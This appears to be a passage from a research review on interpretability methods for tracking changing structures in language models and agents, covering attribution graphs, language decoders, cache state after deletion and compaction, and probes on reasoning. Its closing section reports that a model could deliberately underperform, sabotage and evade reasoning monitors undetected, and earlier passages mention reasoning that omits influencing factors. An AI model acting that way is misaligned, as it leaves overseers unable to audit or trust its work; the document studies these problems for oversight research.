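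Error nodes are another gap. They influence other nodes, but they have no incoming arrows and researchers can't interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to those words.

The graph also shows only active features. If a model represents the removal of a part by switching a feature off, the graph has no node for that feature. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing two prompts and including features that are active on either. For the boxes story, a researcher could compare the graphs for versions with and without "Remove the watch from Box 1".

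### Matching the nodes of two graphs

Such a comparison requires matching the nodes of one graph with those of another. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the first graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". In the second, Oakland, California and Sacramento occupy the same positions. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the first prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

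Graphs from less similar prompts are harder to match because each node belongs to a particular token, and the errors and attention patterns are specific to each input. The model may also use different features for the same purpose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If a feature is missing from the second graph, the model may have deleted the part it represented, or another feature may now represent that part.

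*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to get a graph for each sentence, but a researcher who wanted to follow a structure over time would still have to match the graphs' parts from sentence to sentence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) avoids matching by comparing the shapes of graphs. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, so the study predicts whether an answer is faithful with a neural network that takes a whole graph as input. The network outputs a single probability, which doesn't describe the structure.

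### Decoders that answer in words

Language decoders can name the parts and their relations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds.

LatentQA, the question-answering decoder from Pan and colleagues, is trained on questions whose answers are known from instructions earlier in the text. For example, a user asks the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The decoder gets a vector from later in the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. If asked about every pair of parts, such a decoder could in principle map a whole structure, as Ye and colleagues did with their dependency probe.

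Karvonen and colleagues use the term "activation oracles" for question-answering decoders of this kind. They answer better if they first learn to reconstruct text from vectors. In one version of this training, the decoder learns to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before a given vector.

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions or known answers. They consist of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser gets a vector h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the lower layers, reads the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of

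‖h − ĥ‖²

by adjusting the reconstructor and by rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The score is the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstructions explain. Always guessing the average vector scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contain information that the vectors should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%.

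### Relations, nesting and order

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name no test that checks for relations, nesting or order. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration, includes a scenario that takes several steps of reasoning but gives no score.

The reconstruction score can't fill this gap, because 20 to 40% of the variation remains unexplained. The J-space is a much smaller part of a vector and still affects what a model does, so the unexplained part could easily include information about who did what to whom.

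Shuffling the points of a description barely reduced the reconstruction score, which suggests that a description works as a list of separate points. A single point could still contain a relation, such as "the lawyer treated the doctor", but shuffling whole points doesn't test whether the reconstructor uses that relation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't currently reveal the algorithms a model runs.

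### Reading or guessing

Suppose a decoder gets a vector from "the chef cooked pasta" and writes that a chef is cooking pasta. It may have read the roles from the vector, or it may have recognised only the topic and guessed the roles from the meaning of the words, as a syntax probe might. A strong decoder could guess a larger structure, such as the plot of a familiar story, in the same way.

The training of natural language autoencoders may encourage such guesses. For the verbaliser's initial training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and trained the verbaliser on the answers. They suggested features such as an unclosed bracket, or a list with its third item missing. If the finished verbaliser outputs a description of an unclosed bracket, it may be repeating a pattern from this training.

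The finished verbalisers make false claims, more often about details than about themes. For a passage on Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. This pattern is worrying because a structure depends on details.

In principle, reconstruction provides a control, because false claims shouldn't help to rebuild the vector. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were noisy. The reconstructor also has the model's lower layers, so it can repeat some of the model's computation. Given only "(3 + 4) × 2", it could compute the 7. If the verbaliser added a 7 that the model had never computed, the reconstructor could ignore it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on texts longer than the descriptions, so the verbaliser can't copy out everything, but a short expression still fits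 in a description.

They also put more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true. This rule could discard real parts of a changing structure, because an intermediate result may exist at only one token.

Writing descriptions without a question avoids the risk of a question suggesting the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. They also suspect that a verbaliser, which sees only one vector, can infer less than a model that can reread the whole text.

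Editing a description gives stronger evidence. After the first line of a poem, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words to match, and rebuilt vectors from both versions. Adding the difference between these vectors to the model's own vector made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

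In another experiment, the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give more odd numbers. The edit may have changed a relation, or a general push towards "penalty" might have had the same effect. As a control, the researchers could write that odd numbers are penalised, which shouldn't make odd answers more common if the first edit changed a relation.

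Attribution graphs can provide an independent check on the descriptions. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, but reported 491 anyway. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and looked back at that answer. In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem and influenced its answer more than the tool's output did.

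To test relations, researchers could use Dawlah and colleagues' pairs of sentences, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". A decoder that recovered only the topic couldn't tell them apart. One that recovered the words in order could still infer the roles from them, so the most informative cases would be those where the model gets the structure wrong. If the decoder repeatedly described the model's mistaken structure instead of the correct one, it would be unlikely to be inferring the roles from the words alone.

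## Models that keep part of their state in text, tools and memory

A language decoder usually describes one activation vector at a time, but an AI agent that writes code can produce millions of them on a single problem. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one collection of coding tasks. Between turns, the scaffold, which is the software around the model, runs the model's commands, stores text and selects the model's next input. The scaffold can therefore keep an agent's plan entirely outside the network and return it to the model later.

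### Where an agent's state is

| Place | What it holds | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation vectors | The computation at the current token | At every layer and token |
| Cache | Keys and values for earlier tokens | Grows with each token |
| Context | Instructions, written reasoning, tool results and messages from other agents | Grows until the scaffold cuts or replaces part of it |
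| Files and databases | Anything the agent or other programs have saved | Whenever a program edits them |

The cache spares the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. Besides the keys that attention uses to select tokens, it stores values, which hold what attention collects from them. In simplified form, a layer computes each token's key and value from the vector h that enters it:

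k = W_K h

v = W_V h

A probe can read the cache much as it reads the residual stream, although the keys and values may preserve only part of h. Files and other agents' messages have no activation vectors to probe until the scaffold puts them into the context as tokens.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model that reasons in text to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. Each run of the model M takes the whole text so far, S_k, and adds one token:

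S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

They conclude that only the text persists, because the model could always recompute the cache from it. This is true only as long as the cache matches the text, which it no longer does if a system deletes some text but keeps cache entries that the model computed while that text was present.

### A to-do list in a coding task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges a cent too much tax. The agent saves a to-do list in a file:

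- A: Find the code that computes the tax
- B: Fix the rounding
- C: Add a test
- D: Update the help page

The agent then decides to add the test before fixing the rounding, so it changes the order to A, C, B, D. When the user mentions that a colleague will update the help page, it deletes D. Many turns later, the context is almost full, and the scaffold replaces it with a summary, a step called context compression or compaction: "The tax code is in cart.py. The new test fails as expected. The rounding still needs fixing." Finally, the agent opens the file to check what is left.

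| Step | File | Context and cache | What a probe could read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the list | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | Each item at its own tokens |
| Reorder it | A, C, B, D | Both versions | Both orders |
| Delete D | A, C, B | All three versions and the user's message | D at its old tokens, and perhaps a later sign that it no longer applies |
| Compact the context | A, C, B | The summary | Whatever the summary's vectors contain about A, B and C |
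| Open the file | A, C, B | The summary and a new copy of the list | The remaining items at new tokens |

Before compaction, probing has the same problem as in the boxes task, because old and current versions of the list are both readable. Compaction removes the old versions and the current one. If a probe for the order of the items then fails on the summary, that may be the correct result, since the network may not represent an order until it reopens the file.

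The table assumes that the model reads the summary from scratch, with none of the old cache.

### Deleted text in the cache

Suppose instead that the scaffold cuts item D out of the middle of the context. Later tokens could attend to D, so their keys and values may still depend on it. *PatchKV* (2026) points out that a formula can correct the positions of these tokens but not their content. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) makes the same point about deleted passages. To remove D's influence completely, the model has to process everything after D again.

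In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives in this way. They gave three open models 600 short histories in which some facts change. In one history, the creator of the character Abe Sapien changes from Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They then blocked all attention to the outdated records and asked about both the earlier and the current facts. The table compares keeping the later tokens' cache entries with recomputing them while the outdated records stay blocked.

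| Model | Earlier facts, entries kept | Earlier facts, recomputed | Current facts, entries kept | Current facts, recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 84.2% | 95.7% |

When the entries were kept, the models could still answer most questions about links they could no longer attend to, so the later tokens must have stored some of those links. In both Qwen models, these leftover links also made answers about the current facts less accurate. Outdated facts can evidently survive in newer vectors, although it was unclear whether an abandoned reading of a garden-path sentence does.

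*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) investigates what the later tokens store. In one test, a policy allows an agent to cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Li changed the status to "shipped" and replaced the cache entries for the status itself, but Llama-3.1-8B still acted on the old status. Recomputing everything after the status fully corrected the decision.

A linear probe could read the conclusion (cancel or deny) from the later tokens. But those tokens might contain only the status, from which a probe could infer the conclusion. To test this, Li kept the status the same and reversed the conclusion by changing one token of the rule. Copying the later tokens' entries from the changed version into the original reversed the decision almost exactly, while copying the entry for the changed token did nothing. The later tokens must therefore hold the conclusion, or something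 close to it. In three Qwen and Llama models, the eight most influential tokens accounted for 74% to 79% of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones.

The influential tokens were often punctuation marks or line breaks, so a probe applied only to the word "shipped" would miss the stored conclusion. In the boxes task, models seemed to do most of the work only after the question appeared. Li's policy makes one conclusion relevant from the start, which may be why the models compute it early.

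A system can also cancel the influence of deleted text without removing it. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small adapter to replace the deleted passage's cache entries with new ones that counteract the passage's effect on later text. In their controlled tests, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, this worked nearly as well as full recomputation and was much faster. But the method leaves all later entries unchanged, so a probe on those entries would give the same output before and after the erasure, even though the model now behaves almost as if the passage had never been there.

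### Leaving the context and coming back

Compaction causes a different problem because it replaces the context with new text. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary, and the agent continues from the summary as though it were the full record. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the agent chooses when to compact, for instance after finding the cause of a bug and before fixing it. The scaffold keeps the original task unchanged, but the agent loses anything else from the earlier history that the summary omits.

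An agent's context contains many kinds of information that can change. *ACON* (2025) lists account balances, due dates and conditions such as having to log in first. Some of these items depend on each other, so deleting one can damage another. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed the number to 18 and said to use the earlier unit. When they hid the whole first record, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers. When they hid only the old number, all eight models answered all 60 questions correctly. An outdated record can therefore contain information that is still in use, and a probe that labels whole records as current or deleted would miss this.

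*CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that errors build up when a model summarises its own summaries, and instead shortens the history by fixed rules, mostly by cutting tool calls and their outputs. The damage from compaction also depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacts the context of successful runs at different points and checks whether the agent can still finish. Compacting later did more harm in search tasks but less in coding tasks.

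The main difficulty for a probe is telling whether an item is the same one as before. When the agent opens the to-do file, "Fix the rounding" appears at new tokens with new vectors. The wording suggests that it is still item B, but if the list contained "Run the tests" twice and the agent deleted one of them, the remaining item could be either. The network's vectors may not show which one remains, because the old vectors are gone and the summary may not mention the deletion. If the scaffold gives every item a permanent number and records each change to the file, the researcher can link vectors from different times to the same item.

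### Probes along written reasoning

For a probe trained on single passages, an agent's run also contains unfamiliar input, such as error logs, code and summaries written by the model. Work on reasoning models gives some idea of how well probes work on such input.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that often reach several intermediate answers before settling on a final one. They split the reasoning into sections at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to judge whether each section's answer was correct. They then trained a small probe to predict that judgement from the last layer's vector at the end of the section.

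The table shows how well probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transferred between datasets. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain maths problems, and KnowLogic contains logic problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
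| GSM8K | | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | |

Ranking transferred fairly well between the maths datasets, but the predicted probabilities were less reliable. On AIME, they differed from the true share of correct answers by an average of 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME, and by 0.25 to 0.31 for the others. Such errors matter if a scaffold acts when the probe's output passes a fixed threshold. On MATH, stopping the model once a probe gave at least an 85% probability that the answer was correct cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%, but the same threshold could easily be wrong for another kind of problem.

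Zhang and colleagues also report that a probe can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written it. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a section and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. The ranking scores are better evidence that the vectors contain useful information.

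*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied vectors from written reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately, and used a probe to predict which vectors would lead to the right answer. On average, 17% of the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B did so. Because this target depends on what the vector does in the model, it is closer to measuring how the model uses the vector than a correctness label is.

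*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks a probe's output from token to token to forecast the model's final output. The probe computes several numbers at each token and keeps the largest value of each over the sequence. This works well for detecting additions but less well for deletions, because the stored maxima cannot fall when the model stops using an idea.

Interventions can show which parts of the reasoning matter. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from checking its answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested the effect of individual sentences. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten difficult maths problems and had the model continue 100 times with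 and without a given sentence. Sentences containing plans or doubts changed the final answer more than sentences containing calculations.

They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on every later sentence. The resulting graph grows with the text and has no fixed list of parts. Its links are uncertain, because they correlated at only 0.20 with links found by generating alternative continuations, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

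The size of a link also doesn't show how the two sentences are related. In one solution, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies the five digits by four and gets 20. The leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. The sentence with the 20 could have a strong link to a later sentence that uses the 20 or to one that corrects it.

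### Probes on agent runs

Most probes on agents predict a single label at each step. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, even when the agent doesn't act accordingly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains probes on sparse autoencoder features to predict whether a tool is needed and whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) probes the last token of a tool call to predict whether the call is correct. *Structured but Silent* (2026) comes closer to probing for a structure. It tests whether the vectors contain the set of capabilities a request requires, but that set describes the request rather than how the work on it changes.

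*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for each step of a run to predict success or failure, so it has no probe for steps beyond those in training.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found a more basic problem with such predictions. In their example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives the easy task a 10% risk of failure and the hard one 90% scores 0.90 at ranking failures above successes across all 20 runs. But within either task it scores exactly 0.50, because it gives every run of that task the same risk.

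Scores from large collections of runs have the same weakness, since almost all the comparisons are between different tasks. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty scored 0.945. On runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Hidden-state probes were also weak at this stage, though predictions improved later in the run. Stopping bad runs early was worthwhile only if the score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The paper also cites a study by Bulut in which predictions of correct reasoning largely reflected the difficulty of the problem, which may also explain some of the success of Zhang and colleagues' probes.

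A probe for a to-do list could go wrong in a similar way. Most items are finished late in a run, so a probe that detects only how much time has passed would appear to track the list. To rule this out, a researcher could compare runs in which the agent has finished different items by the same step. None of these studies makes that comparison or follows a changing structure through both the text and the activations.

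### Comparing the record with the activations

Reading the file is the easiest way to find out what is on the list. The file gives the exact wording and order, and it can hold any number of items. But it shows only what the agent saved, which may not determine the agent's next action.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on). The program needs each number to compute the next, but the numbers don't reveal its method. It could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. An observer would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and misunderstand the record, although the program would work just as well. Written reasoning could in principle work the same way. The paper cites experiments in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had influenced their answers, and others in which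 researchers trained models to give correct answers after irrelevant reasoning.

If the file and a probe agree that B comes next, this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because once the agent has opened the file, its words are in the context and the probe may only be detecting those words. Cases where the text and the activations differ are more informative. Li created such cases by giving later tokens the cache entries for the wrong conclusion while leaving the status correct. The model followed the wrong conclusion. But when it reasoned in writing first, it could go back to the status, and in an 8-billion-parameter model, updating the status alone was then enough to correct the decision. The model therefore doesn't always rely on the same source.

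Older networks with external memory offer a cleaner comparison. The neural Turing machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced in 2014, connects a network to a table of numbers. At each step the network chooses a weight w_i for every row, a list e of amounts to erase and a list a of numbers to add. Row i then changes from M_i to

M_i ⊙ (1 − w_i e) + w_i a

A researcher can record every change to this memory, including deletions. In related designs the memory is a stack. On a task such as matching brackets, the correct stack is known at every step, so the researcher can compare it with both the external memory and a probe of the network's own vector. The network may keep some of the structure in that vector, and even a complete record of the memory would miss that part.

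For current language models, the written record may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When pushed to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in general alignment tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

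OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long plan with many changing parts should be harder to keep out of the text than a single decision, such as a decision to underperform on a test. The probes on agents are also designed to read single decisions.
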